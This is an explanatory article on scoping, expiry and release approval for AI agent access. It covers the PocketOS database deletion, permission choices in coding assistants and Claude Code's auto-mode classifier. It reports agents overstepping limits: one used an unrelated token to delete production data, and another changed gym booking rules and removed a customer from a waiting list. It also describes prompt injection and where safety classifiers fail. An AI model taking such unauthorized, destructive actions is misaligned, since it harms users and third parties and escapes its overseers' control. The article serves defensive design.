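# Time-limited and task-scoped access for AI agents, with separate approval for release

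## Kinds of agent access, how long each lasts, and what counts as a release

An AI agent is a software system in which a language model pursues a goal by operating other software. It can open files, query databases, send messages and run programs, but only if someone gives it access. An access grant is a decision that lets an agent perform certain operations on certain resources under stated conditions. Companies have written such grants for employees and ordinary programs for decades, but the practice suits agents poorly. A job may take an agent only a few minutes, nobody knows its exact steps beforehand, and the person who sets it up has good reason to grant too much access rather than risk the agent stopping halfway.

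Agent access commonly goes wrong in two ways. It may last longer or reach further than the job requires, or the access that lets an agent make something may also let it publish the result, although nobody decided to release it.

For example, a company might ask an agent to create a web page for a new desk lamp. The agent reads a project folder of specifications and photographs, queries the sales database once to see which features helped sell earlier models, and drafts the page. Its account also allows it to publish the page on the company's website. The agent therefore has four permissions (read, query, write and publish), and they should be treated differently.

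### How an agent acts

A language model only produces text. A host program, which engineers often call a harness, turns some of that text into action. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop in which the host shows the model a list of tools and the model outputs a structured call that names a tool and its arguments. The host executes the call and returns the result to the model, which may influence the next call. For the lamp page, the model might output a call to a sales-query tool with a product category and a date range. The host would then connect to the database and fetch the numbers.

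The database responds only to callers with a credential, the secret or signed object, such as a key or token, that an agent presents to use a grant. Many credentials are bearer tokens. Jones and Hardt (2012), in *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework*, part of a technical standard for letting one program act on a user's account with another service, define a bearer token as one that anyone who possesses it can use in any way that any other possessor can. Saltzer and Schroeder (1975), in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, describe an earlier form of the idea, a "capability", which they define as an unforgeable ticket that a computer system accepts as proof of authority.

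A valid credential works for a thief who has copied it from a log, or for an agent that finds it in a file nobody meant the agent to use. It also works for the intended agent acting on the wrong instructions, such as a sentence that an attacker has planted in a document the agent reads (a prompt injection). Surapani and colleagues point out that, with a fixed key, the service cannot distinguish any of these from normal use.

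*The Agent Access Model* (Silverlock), a reference design from the network company Cloudflare, describes a stronger credential. Each token is tied to a second key that stays with the host program, so a stolen token is useless on its own. This protects against theft but not misuse, because the second key proves only that a request came from the right host, and the host will sign bad requests too.

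Written instructions are even weaker. With "do not publish" in its prompt, the lamp agent is less likely to publish, but it still can if its account has that access. Silverlock therefore places enforcement in the host program and the network, outside the text that the model reads.

### Scope and lifetime

The scope of a grant is the set of operations and resources it covers, and its lifetime is how long it stays usable. Software treats the two separately, although people often use "limited" for both. In the standard by Jones and Hardt, a token has separate attributes for scope and duration. A server returns "invalid token" if the token has expired, and "insufficient scope" if it is unexpired but its scope is too narrow for the request.

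A grant of access can be short but broad, or long but narrow. Most companies would not worry about an agent that could read one public price list forever. A ten-minute right to delete anything in a database is riskier, because shortening a grant does not narrow its scope and most destructive operations take seconds.

Silverlock gives a sample grant limited by both task and time, in which a named agent, for a named task, may read tables A, B and C for the next ten minutes. Real systems often cannot express limits this specific. Surapani and colleagues note that a typical OAuth scope is a label such as "files.read", which does not specify the documents, the purpose or the number of uses, and does not end when the task ends. An agent given that label for one task could also read unrelated files, such as those in the payroll folder.

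The underlying principle is least privilege. Saltzer and Schroeder held that every program and every user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". They argued that this limits the damage from an accident or error and leaves fewer programs to audit when somebody suspects misuse. Their wording limits how long access should last as well as how broad it should be, because no privileges are necessary once the job is complete.

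### The four classes of access

Most grants to agents fall into one of four classes, which differ mainly in the event that ends them.

| Class | What starts it | What ends it | Suitable use | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent access (standing access) | Somebody issues a permission with no end date | Somebody removes it | A long-running service with one narrow, low-risk job, such as reading a public status page | The reason for the access disappears and the access stays |
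| Project-scoped access | The agent joins a project | The project closes, or the agent leaves it | Reading a project's working files | Projects fade out without a closing date, and new files enter the folder after the grant |
| Conversation-scoped access | The user allows an operation during a conversation or session | The conversation or session ends | Repeated, reversible steps in one sitting, such as editing a draft | The conversation turns to another subject while the permission stays open |
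| Temporary access | A particular action or task calls for it | The action completes, the task ends, or a short timer runs out | One query of sensitive data, one deployment | Frequent requests wear down the approver, and a timer can outlast the task or cut it short |

Project-scoped access limits both scope and lifetime, since the project determines which resources are included and what event ends the access. The other three names, including "conversation-scoped", describe only lifetime, so each of those grants needs a separately defined scope.

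Expiry ends a grant at a time set in advance. Revocation deliberately cancels a grant before it would otherwise end. Permanent access has no expiry, so it ends only if somebody remembers to revoke it. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by six national cyber agencies, illustrates the risk with an invented case. An organization gives a procurement agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and evaluates the permissions only once, at deployment. An attacker later compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow, inherits the agent's privileges and uses them to modify contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because the actions come from a trusted agent.

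Shorter grants need revocation too. Surapani and colleagues list reasons to cancel a grant early, including a leaked credential, an abnormal pattern of calls, and a change to the model or its prompt. They also describe "authorization decay", in which authority that was valid at the start becomes stale or excessive as the work moves on. For example, a token may still have forty minutes left when the task is complete. People use an expiry time as a substitute for the end of the task because software can read the time far more easily than it can detect that a task has ended.

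An agent's access can also widen without anyone editing the grant. If an agent has approval to read a calendar and its operator later connects an email tool, the agent can do things the original approver never considered. Surapani and colleagues want each such addition to trigger a new approval.

### Classifying a request

When an agent asks for access, or a person sets it up, five questions settle the class. They work best in this order:

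1. Which operation does the agent need: reading, writing, deleting, sending, publishing?
2. On which resource, named as exactly as the system allows?
3. Until what event does the agent need it?
4. Can somebody reverse the operation, and at what cost?
5. Does the operation have any effect outside the workspace?

The operation and resource define the scope of a grant. Both need to be specific, because nobody can judge whether "website access" is reversible. The event that ends the access determines its class. Whether the action needs its own human approval depends on its reversibility and outside effect, however brief the grant. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners similarly advise organizations to classify agent actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility. They add that designers or operators, not the agent, must decide when an action requires a human.

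In August 2026, an AI assistant that had been asked to make a booking at an Australian gym made unapproved changes in the booking system so that it could reserve classes further ahead than the rules allowed, according to GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026). It also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not put that customer back. A permission to reserve one open place for one member would cover the booking but not these other actions, all of which a permission to "use the booking system" would cover.

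For the lamp page the answers come out as follows.

| Permission | Class | Event that ends it | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the project folder | Project-scoped | The company closes the lamp project | The agent will return to the folder for corrections, and reading changes nothing |
| Write the draft in the folder | Conversation-scoped | The drafting conversation ends | Many small edits, all reversible from an earlier version |
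| Query the sales data | Temporary | The database returns the result | One use, on sensitive data |
| Publish the page | Temporary, and only after a release approval | The website confirms that one publication, or the approval lapses | Outside effect, and hard to undo |

Nothing here requires permanent access. Ending the grant for the sales query stops further queries, but the figures already retrieved stay in the conversation, and the agent could still write them into the page.

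Silverlock describes a similar case, in which a nightly finance agent collects a settlement report from a payment processor, compares it with two ledgers and posts a summary to a chat channel, all within a ten-minute limit. The host withholds the report from the model until the system has closed the routes to the processor and to vendor support. The agent then reads an instruction planted in a ledger memo to attach the full account history to a support case, but the request fails. The summary has a fixed format that allows a status and some totals but no free text. Silverlock acknowledges that the design cannot prevent leaks through a compromised destination or a format that allows too much. The lamp company could close most routes in the same way, but a product page is free text by nature, so somebody has to read it before it goes out.

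### What the extra time amounts to

Suppose the sales query takes 10 minutes, including retries, and the company issues a credential that works for 90 days. Ninety days is 129,600 minutes, so the credential stays valid for 12,960 times as long as the query takes. Jones and Hardt advise issuing bearer tokens that last an hour or less. A one-hour token would stay valid for 6 times as long as the query takes.

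Excess scope multiplies the exposure. If the credential opens 30 tables and the query uses only one, the company has exposed 30 × 12,960 = 388,800 times as many table-minutes as the job requires. Limiting the credential to one table removes the factor of 30, and limiting it to ten minutes removes the factor of 12,960.

These numbers measure how long access could be misused, not the probability of harm, so 12,960 does not mean "12,960 times more dangerous". A key to a low-value table may exist for 90 days without consequence, while a ten-minute right to delete production data can do all its damage in the first second. A short lifetime does reliably limit how long a leaked copy stays useful. If a 90-day key leaks on day 3, whoever finds it has up to 87 days to try it.

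### Preparation and release

Preparation is work that produces or changes an artifact without putting it into use or showing it to its audience. A release action lets an artifact have effects outside, for example by publishing a page, sending an email, merging code into production, or deploying a program. Drafting the lamp page is preparation, while making it visible on the website is a release action.

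Whether an action is preparation or release depends on its effect, whatever the button is called. A "draft" at a web address that anyone can open has already been released. Saving code to a branch is a release if the company has an automated system that deploys whatever is saved there; otherwise it is preparation. Posting the page to an all-staff channel is also a release, to an internal audience.

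A work approval is permission to prepare an artifact, or acceptance of its content. A release approval is permission to release one identified artifact to one identified destination. One reason to keep them separate is that judging whether an artifact is good takes different information from deciding whether it may go out now, to a particular audience. For example, a product manager can judge the copy on a lamp's web page without knowing that the safety certificate hasn't arrived, or that a retailer has an exclusive until Monday.

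Facts can also change between approval and release. Copy that was right on Tuesday is wrong on Thursday if the price has changed. An agent may also keep editing the page after the manager approves it. Binding guards against such edits by making an approval valid only for the exact action, target and content that the approver saw.

Release is often hard to undo, whereas a bad draft only takes time to fix. The company can take the page down, but by then customers have read it, search engines have copied it, and someone may have ordered a lamp at the old price.

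Published advice agrees that high-risk actions need separate approval. Surapani and colleagues would let low-risk reads proceed on a narrow token, but would require fresh approval from the responsible person or policy for external messages, permission changes, payments, deletions and deployments. (A deletion releases nothing, but it is also hard to undo.) The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners want human approval before any high-impact action. In Silverlock's design, an approval for a high-risk action names a fixed resource, scope and lifetime, and cannot widen what the task already permits. This advice is engineering judgement, with no measurement of how much harm the extra approval prevents.

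The serious objection is that people who are asked to approve many harmless requests soon click yes without reading. Silverlock cites Windows User Account Control, which asked for confirmation so often that users stopped paying attention. Surapani and colleagues add that tired users choose "remember my approval", which turns temporary grants into a permanent one. An extra approval in the wrong place can therefore leave a company with more open access than it had before.

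That objection is much weaker against asking at release than against asking at every step. The lamp agent can make two hundred edits inside its folder without approval, and the company then decides only whether that version may go to a particular address that day. Surapani and colleagues recommend that such a prompt show the operation, the destination, the content and the sources that influenced it, and let the person edit or narrow the request as well as approve or refuse it. In a two-person shop, the same person may approve both access and release within a minute, which is fine if they have considered each decision. For frequent releases that are easy to reverse, a written rule can replace the person's approval, as deployment rules do at many software companies.

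### Two keys, two people

Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of separation of privilege gives a more general reason to split a decision. A mechanism that needs two keys, such as their example of a bank safe-deposit box, is more robust than one that needs only one, because different people can hold the keys, and then no single accident, deception or breach of trust is enough to open it. For the lamp page, the keys would be the agent's request and the release approval, and the website would publish only after receiving both.

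Requiring two keys adds little protection if one person holds both. *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies* (David Clark and David Wilson, 1987) describes how businesses address this through separation of duty, which divides an operation into parts and assigns each part to a different person. In purchasing, one employee authorizes the order, a second records the delivery, a third records the invoice and a fourth authorizes the payment. Making a false payment then requires several people to act together.

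For agents, the rule means that the one writing the lamp page should not approve its release or hold the publishing credential while it writes. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend separate roles for agents, such as one that reads and one that acts. They accept approval by several agents for moderate-stakes actions and add a human for high-stakes ones. Several agents are a poor substitute for several people, however, because copies of one model may make the same mistake. The agencies also warn that a single compromised agent can exploit the consensus mechanism meant to catch it.

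## The PocketOS deletion and the token that allowed it

In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses to manage reservations, payments and vehicle records. The agent was built into the code editor Cursor and ran Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. PocketOS kept the database with Railway, a cloud hosting company. Nobody had asked the agent to delete anything. It found a token that PocketOS used to manage web addresses, and Railway accepted the same token for deleting data.

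### The sequence of events

The fullest account comes from the company's founder, Jer Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent was doing a routine task in staging, a copy of the system that developers use for tests, when it hit a credential mismatch. It tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a Railway volume, the virtual disk on which a database keeps its data. That required a token, and the agent found one in a file unrelated to its task. It then sent one request to Railway's API, the interface through which programs send Railway commands. The request contained the token, the command "volumeDelete" and a volume ID, but did not name an environment. The volume held production data, the live records of PocketOS's customers. Crane says the deletion took nine seconds. It also deleted the volume's backups, because Railway stored them in the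 same volume, and the newest backup PocketOS could still use was three months old.

The deletion happened on Friday, April 24. Crane, writing on Saturday, says it happened the previous afternoon and calls April 23 the day before the deletion. Cyber Security News' *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026) gives the date as Friday, April 25, but April 25 was a Saturday.

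Crane alerted Railway within ten minutes. The next morning, people arrived to collect cars and the rental businesses had no record of them. Crane spent the day helping the businesses rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not say whether it could recover the data. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* describes a 30-hour outage, but Crane's figure refers to the wait for Railway's answer. By the time of the post, PocketOS had restored the old backup and its customers were working again, but three months of records were missing.

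Computing reports that the recovery took two days. Crane announced it in a post dated April 27, which Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) reproduces. Railway's account, Mahmoud Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, confirms that the customer got all the data back. Abdelwahab writes that Railway keeps offsite "disaster backups" for every customer, and that the API call had made the backups look unavailable in the dashboard. He does not specify which copy the recovered data came from.

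PocketOS could not have counted on this. Eleven days earlier, another customer had deleted the wrong production volume with the same command and asked for help on Railway's forum (antjanlaban (2026), in *Postgres volume lost*). A Railway employee replied that the API deleted volumes immediately and permanently, and that the 48-hour recovery window applied only to deletions made in the dashboard.

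### The agent's explanation

Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume, then published its answer, which Crane calls a confession. The agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion "would be scoped to staging only", had not checked whether the environments shared a volume ID, and had violated every principle it was given.

The agent's answer is weak evidence of the cause. A language model writes such an answer afterwards, from the text in its context. When a user asks about a disaster, the model is likely to produce an apology with a list of faults, whatever the cause was. The guess about staging may be accurate, since the request named no environment, but the request is better evidence of that than the answer is.

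The answer is also imprecise about the rules. The rule it quotes forbids destructive commands in git, a version-control program, and deleting a volume is not a git command. Cyber Security News reported this as a rule against any destructive command without user approval. Even a rule that broad would have been only text in the prompt, which Crane calls "advisory, not enforcing".

### What the token was for and what it could do

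Crane had created the token to add and remove custom domains, the web addresses of PocketOS's services, with Railway's command-line tool. According to Abdelwahab, the token was long-lived and covered the whole account, the widest scope Railway offers. Railway's authentication guide gives deletion as the way to end such a token, so the access was permanent unless someone deleted the token. Changing a domain takes minutes and happens occasionally, so temporary access to one project's domain settings would have been enough.

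Crane and Railway disagree about whether PocketOS could have chosen a token with narrower access. Crane wrote that Railway's tokens could not be limited by operation, environment or resource, and that every token was "effectively root", with unlimited authority. Abdelwahab replied that Railway had four levels of access. The table combines those levels with information from the authentication guide and Railway's *Public API*.

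| Credential | What it reaches | What ends it | Could it have reached the production volume? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account token | Everything the user can access, in every workspace | Somebody deletes it | Yes, and this is the kind the agent found |
| Workspace token | Every project in one workspace | Somebody deletes it | Yes, if it belonged to the workspace with that project |
| Project token | One environment in one project | Somebody deletes it | Possibly, if it was for the production environment |
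| OAuth access token | Workspaces or projects the user selects, at viewer, member or admin level | It expires after one hour, though the program may be able to renew it | Only if the user had selected that project, at a sufficient level |

Crane was wrong about environments and resources. In a forum thread from well before the incident, a customer named pascal was using a project token. But Crane was largely right about operations. The three kinds of token that users can create in the dashboard differ in which resources they reach, and Railway's documentation describes no version limited to domain changes or to reading. Customers had asked for one, including a user in a thread started by mariocodesforfun who wanted a read-only token for more peace of mind when using Railway's command-line tool with AI agents.

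Railway accepts part of the blame for the choice of token. Abdelwahab concedes that the token creation process "didn't make it obvious which one to pick", and that the easiest option gave more access than the work required. The company had known of the problem for months. In a January product update, Railway (2026) wrote that customers connecting another platform had to create a token with the right scope and "hope they didn't mess up the permissions".

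### Which change would have prevented the loss

A token that could only change domains would have prevented the deletion, because Railway would have refused the request. But Railway offered no such token. Its narrowest alternative was a project token, which might not have helped. PocketOS's customers presumably used domains in the production environment, and a project token for that environment might have covered the production volume too. Railway does reject some requests from project tokens, as pascal found, so it might have rejected the deletion request. Abdelwahab's statement that "the right scope existed" is therefore doubtful for changing domains.

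Expiry would have helped only if the token had expired before the agent found it. Crane does not say when he created it. A 90-day token created in February would still have worked on April 24. A one-hour token would almost certainly have expired, unless somebody had been changing a domain just beforehand. But the deletion took nine seconds, so any token still valid would have allowed it. Expiry also achieves little if a program on the same machine can renew the token without anyone's approval.

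If Crane had revoked the token as routine cleanup after setting up the domains, it would no longer have worked when the agent found it. But somebody would have had to remember to revoke a token that seemed harmless and might be needed again. Once the agent had sent its request, nobody could have revoked the token in time to stop the deletion.

Keeping the token out of the agent's reach would have prevented the deletion, whatever the token's scope or age. PocketOS could have run the agent in a container, an isolated part of the computer, with only the files and credentials for the staging task. That would not have required a new feature from Railway or knowledge of what the token could do. The container would have to keep every other credential from the agent, including the login that Railway's command-line tool stores on the machine.

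Confirmation would have helped only if the agent could not give it itself. Crane wants Railway to require a step that an agent cannot complete, and suggests typing the volume's name or approving by text message or email. Typing the name is a poor test, because an agent that can send a volume's ID can usually look up the volume's name. Railway's local server for agents has a similar weakness. It returns a preview of a destructive action and then requires the value "confirm: true", which an agent can supply itself unless its host program stops to ask the user. A message to Crane's phone would have stopped the deletion if Crane had read it before approving.

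Such a confirmation message would also delay legitimate automation. Abdelwahab explains that deployment scripts rely on the API carrying out authenticated commands immediately. Confirmation also does little to stop users who wrongly believe they have selected the right target. The customer who lost a volume on April 13 meant to delete a different one, and might well have confirmed the choice.

### Railway's remedies

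Railway's main change was to delay deletion through the API by 48 hours, as the dashboard already did. *How We Oops-Proofed Infrastructure Deletion on Railway*, which Abdelwahab wrote before the incident, describes the mechanism. When a user deletes a volume in the dashboard, the system checks that the user is an administrator and asks for two-factor authentication if the account has it. It then marks the volume with a deletion time and emails the administrators. If somebody cancels within 48 hours, the system restores the volume; otherwise it destroys the data. The code also deleted volumes immediately when a request did not ask for a delay. Railway now delays the deletion of backups as well, so that a mistaken command does not destroy them immediately.

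The delay has caused problems for customers. One, meirelon, kept repeating a deletion because the volume stayed visible while it waited in the queue, according to *Detached volumes can't be deleted*. Another could not deploy a new service because the old volume still counted against a storage limit, according to the forum thread *Volume stuck in deletion grace period blocking new deployments*.

The grace period also covers only some ways of losing data. In May a customer replaced a production volume by mistake, and the reply in *Production Data Loss* (muckenhammer-create, 2026) said that deleting a volume has a grace period but wiping it does not. Railway's *Backups* still warns that wiping a volume deletes all its backups. An agent with the database password could also empty the tables without deleting the volume, which would leave no deletion to cancel. For such mistakes, Railway's *Back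 Up and Restore Postgres* recommends continuous archiving, which can restore a database to a chosen moment but must be enabled beforehand. It also recommends keeping copies outside the project, since only those survive if somebody deletes the project or the volume.

The other protections Abdelwahab lists already existed. The day before the incident, Railway had announced a new connection for agents that uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting AI applications to outside tools. De Arkland explains in *Better Rails for Agents* that the user approves access in a browser, selects which workspaces and projects the agent may reach, and can revoke the grant later. The agent's program receives a short-lived token, and no token file stays on the disk.

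Limiting the connection to selected projects would have kept the staging agent away from production if the user had selected only a staging project and the agent had found no other token. The default has since changed. According to Railway's current documentation, the connection now reuses the user's command-line login unless the user chooses the browser method, which is where projects are selected. The server marks destructive actions, but the program the agent runs in determines whether anyone has to confirm them.

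Railway also has staged changes, which separate preparation from release. A user or agent can add a service or remove a database in a draft, and nothing takes effect until somebody reviews the differences and presses "Deploy". However, Railway's *Staged Changes* notes that networking changes apply immediately. PocketOS's agent bypassed this review by calling the API directly.

### Undo in place of approval, and its limit

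Abdelwahab's general rule is to "make the destructive thing slow, make the recoverable thing fast". There is a good case for preferring this to more approvals, because an approver has to notice the mistake beforehand, while an undo period lets people reverse it afterwards, when it is usually obvious. An undo period also doesn't interrupt routine work, and it protects equally against an agent's guess, a faulty script and a tired engineer. Crane noticed the loss within ten minutes, so a 48-hour undo window would have reduced the incident to a short interruption.

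The delay before permanent deletion has to fit when people are available to notice the deletion, since a two-day delay that starts on Friday afternoon ends on Sunday afternoon. The agent's credential must also not allow it to end the delay early, or the agent could delete the data and then cancel the delay to make the deletion permanent.

A disclosure cannot be undone, as a break-in at Railway six months later illustrates. *Incident Report* (Cooper, Saraceno and colleagues, 2026) describes how an attacker broke into the company's build servers on October 20 and took a credential meant only for completing software builds. Another internal system also accepted it, so the credential, like Crane's token, could do more than its owner intended. Railway revoked it ten hours after the break-in, but the attacker had already copied Railway's source code, which they used to find further ways in. The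 attacker eventually decrypted stored customer settings from up to about 100,000 workspaces.

Railway then invalidated every user session and token, and *Security Disclosure* (Cooper, 2026) advised all customers to replace every key they had stored on Railway. Replacing a key prevents further use of the old one but does not undo earlier misuse. TechRadar's *Cloud hosting firm Railway says recent breach leads to $740,000* reports about $740,000 in unauthorized AI use on the stolen keys.

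Messages also can't always be undone. A mail system can hold an email for a few minutes before sending it, but it cannot undo the disclosure once someone has read it. Messages and other disclosures therefore still need approval before release, even where everything else can be undone.

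## Permission choices in coding assistants, from one use to always

Crane created the Railway token for a specific purpose. Developers who work with a coding assistant often grant access with less thought, by answering prompts. When the assistant proposes a command, the developer picks from a few permission choices. The choice may cover only that command, or it may last until somebody finds the saved permission and deletes it.

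Anthropic documents these choices in detail for its coding assistant, Claude Code. OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini in Android Studio, an editor for building Android apps, offer similar choices but save them differently.

### What each choice saves

In Manual mode, the default until August 2026, Claude Code asks before most actions that edit files, reach the network or run shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system). Anthropic's documentation shows the prompt for "npm test", a command that runs a project's tests. The user can answer "No", answer "Yes", answer "Yes" with "don't ask again" for commands that match "npm test *", or answer "Yes" and switch the session to auto mode, in which software reviews the actions.

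A plain "Yes" allows one run and saves nothing. "Don't ask again" writes a rule to a settings file in the repository, the folder where git tracks the project's code. The rule applies to every later session anywhere in that repository. The asterisk in the rule stands for any text, so the rule also covers the test command with extra options. To remove the rule, the user types "/permissions", which lists every rule and the file it comes from. Removing it takes effect at the agent's next tool call.

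An earlier version of Anthropic's *Configure permissions* documentation lists saved command approvals as permanent and file edit approvals as lasting until the session ends. Resuming an old session does not restore its permissions, according to Agent Workspace's summary of a study of Claude Code's design. Reversibility would suggest longer approvals for edits than for commands, since git can restore an edited file but cannot undo a command that has sent a message or deleted a database. Convenience probably explains the difference, because developers run the same few commands every day.

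According to Mintlify, a Codex user can accept an operation once, for the session, or as an addition to the policy. The session choice covers identical operations until Codex restarts. An addition to the policy persists, and OpenAI explains that Codex writes it to a rules file in the user's home folder, outside the project. A command that a developer allows while working on the lamp page can therefore run without a prompt in every other project on that computer. Codex reads its rules at startup, so a user who deletes one from the file also has to restart Codex for the change to take effect.

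Gemini in Android Studio offers "Allow" for one-time tasks and "Always allow" for trusted, repeated work. According to Google's *Manage agent permissions*, a high-level permission, such as writing files, automatically authorizes all related sub-tools. Users can review their permissions in a settings panel. Google does not mention an expiry or say whether "Always allow" applies to one project or all projects.

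| Choice | Storage | What it covers | What ends it | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code: "Yes" | None | The action in the prompt | The action finishes | Temporary |
| Claude Code: edits for the session | The running session | File edits | The session ends | Conversation-scoped |
| Claude Code: "don't ask again" for a command | A settings file in the repository | Commands that match a pattern, anywhere in the repository | The user removes the rule with "/permissions" | Permanent, for one repository |
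| Codex: accept once | None | The operation in the prompt | The operation finishes | Temporary |
| Codex: accept for the session | The running session | Identical operations | Codex restarts | Conversation-scoped |
| Codex: add to policy | A rules file in the user's home folder | Commands with the same beginning, in any project | The user deletes the rule and restarts Codex | Permanent |
| Gemini: "Allow" | Not documented | A one-time task | Presumably the end of the task | Temporary |
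| Gemini: "Always allow" | The editor's permission settings | The permission and its related sub-tools | The user changes it in the settings panel | Permanent |

### Permissions that last longer or cover more than they seem to

Claude Code stores a saved command rule in the project's repository and applies it only there, but the rule doesn't expire when the project ends, as project-scoped access would. If the lamp company closes the project and a developer opens the repository a year later to fix a typo, the rule still applies. Deleting that copy of the repository would also delete the rule, but few people would think of that as revoking access.

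A session can also last for days. If a developer leaves Codex open over the weekend, the permissions granted on Friday still apply on Monday, when the developer may be working on a different task.

A permission rule can allow more than its wording suggests. The command "npm test" runs whatever script the project defines as its tests, so a permission for the command also covers later versions of that script. Anthropic warns that some tools exist to run other commands, and a general rule for such a tool allows any command that follows it. Claude Code reduces this risk by offering only a one-time approval when the prompt cannot show everything a saved rule would allow. If the user saves an approval for several commands joined together, Claude Code writes a separate rule for each one that needs approval.

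Codex may suggest a rule, which OpenAI advises users to review carefully. According to *Codex CLI Smart Approvals* (2026), a rule can include examples of commands it should and should not match. If an example contradicts the rule, Codex reports an error and does not load the file. A developer can use these examples to confirm that a rule for viewing a project's history does not also allow publishing changes to the project.

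Saved permissions can also reach other people. A team can use version control to share Claude Code's permission settings with every developer. Each developer must accept a dialog that lists the repository's allow rules before those rules apply. A permission that one person added for convenience may then apply to people who never saw the original request.

### Whether the action matches the approval

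Even a one-time approval can go wrong if the product does something different from what the user approved. Binding is meant to prevent this. In *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) examined 17 security advisories (public notices of security flaws) for agent products. Vendors had fixed all 17 flaws. Santos-Grueiro excluded cases in which the agent forged its approval or acted without one, so every case involved a real approval, an allowlist entry or an operator's policy.

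In 12 advisories, the product executed something the approval did not cover, although nothing had changed since the approval was given. In the other five, the approval remained in effect after the facts it was based on had changed.

| What somebody had approved | What was different when the product acted | Advisories |
|---|---|---|
| A command as the screen displayed it | The display had left out some of the command's arguments, the details that tell a program what to do | 2 |
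| A command with certain arguments | The arguments | 2 |
| A command that runs a certain program | The program | 2 |
| An operation in one place | The directory or the machine | 3 |
| A request with certain environment settings | The settings | 1 |
| One fixed version of a plugin | The version | 1 |
| The scripts of a trusted folder | The folder the scripts came from | 1 |
| A script, program, folder or server entry | Its content, or what its name pointed to, had changed since the approval | 4 |
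| An action waiting in a queue | The operator had tightened the policy since the approval | 1 |

The 17 advisories show that every mismatch in the table has occurred in a product people were using. Thirteen of them concern OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, and Cursor and Claude Code account for two each, so the counts do not show which mismatch is most common among agents in general. Santos-Grueiro does not estimate a failure rate.

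Making approvals expire sooner would not have helped in the 12 cases, because the mismatch could occur seconds after the user said yes. The product had to show or record more of what the user was approving, or compare the action with that record before running it. For example, after one fix, OpenClaw's "Allow Always" permission keeps a command's arguments as well as its name. Claude Code now checks that the plugin version it fetched matches the one in the user's settings.

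In the five cases where something changed, the product needed to recheck the facts before acting. OpenClaw now compares a script with a snapshot taken at approval, so a rewritten script no longer passes. Making approvals expire would reduce this risk by leaving less time for changes, but a script can change within a minute. When Claude Code opens an approved file, it similarly confirms that the path still leads to the same location.

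Most of the fixes check a single fact. Santos-Grueiro proposes a fuller check, in which the service carrying out a change would, at that moment, require a current approval for that exact action and confirm that the facts behind the approval still hold. This is a stricter version of what Surapani and colleagues propose, who want systems to authorize each action when the agent attempts it rather than rely on broad trust from the start of the task. An "always" permission can meet Santos-Grueiro's standard if the product records the permission's full scope and tests each action against it.

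A user cannot easily tell how closely a product ties an approval to a specific action. Santos-Grueiro found that Codex's documentation does not specify what a one-time approval is tied to. OpenAI's separate toolkit for building agents ties each decision to the individual call and to a fingerprint of its arguments, so an approval for one set of arguments does not carry over to another.

### How carefully people approve

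Binding helps only if the person considered the action before approving it. In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accept 93% of permission prompts. By August, the company's figure was 97%, according to Vonk's *Auto mode becomes the default in Claude Code* (2026).

A high acceptance rate does not prove that users are careless, because if 97 of every 100 commands are harmless, a perfectly careful user would also approve 97%. Vonk notes that, by contrast, users in Anthropic's data reject 39% of the plans Claude presents. This suggests that people do exercise judgement over a whole proposal, though they may reject a plan because they want a different design rather than because they consider it dangerous.

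A test with planted commands gives more direct evidence. Hyrax's *Claude Code Goes Auto-Default Aug 14* (2026) describes an Anthropic study in which 1,053 paid testers caught 13.6% of the planted dangerous commands, while Anthropic's automatic reviewer caught 89%. Paid testers may take less care than a developer whose own database is at risk, and Anthropic published the result in support of a product decision. Even so, moderately more careful users would still have missed most of the commands.

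### Automatic approval in Claude Code

Anthropic's response to approval fatigue is auto mode, in which a second AI model, the classifier, reviews actions in place of the user. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) announced it as a preview in March, and it became available to all users in July. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) then announced it as the default on most subscription plans. Anthropic's current documentation lists it as the built-in starting mode for terminal and VS Code sessions on every plan.

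Claude Code first applies the user's saved rules, and it also allows most read-only actions and most edits inside the project. The classifier judges the rest in two stages. The first is a quick yes-or-no decision that leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, the second stage reasons about the same material more carefully and may allow it.

The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the files and web pages it has read. Anthropic removes the explanations so that the agent cannot persuade the classifier to make a bad decision, and removes the outside content to guard against prompt injection. Anthropic also built the classifier to stop an agent that looks for other credentials after an authentication error, much as the agent did in the PocketOS incident.

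Anthropic tested the classifier on three sets of actions in March.

| Test set | Error measured | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees | Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | Dangerous actions allowed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out | Dangerous actions allowed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

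The second stage cuts needless blocks to about a twentieth, but it lets through more of the dangerous actions. The 17% figure is the most relevant to ordinary use because those actions came from real sessions. It is also the least certain, because with only 52 cases the true rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic considers auto mode a substantial improvement for people who had turned off all prompts, but "arguably a regression" for those who review every action carefully.

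In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For example, a request to "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed code change) does not authorize the agent to overwrite the history of a shared branch. In other cases, the classifier treated the user's approval of a similar action earlier as covering the new one. These are also binding errors, but they come from misinterpreting a conversation, while those in the advisories came from products recording or checking too little.

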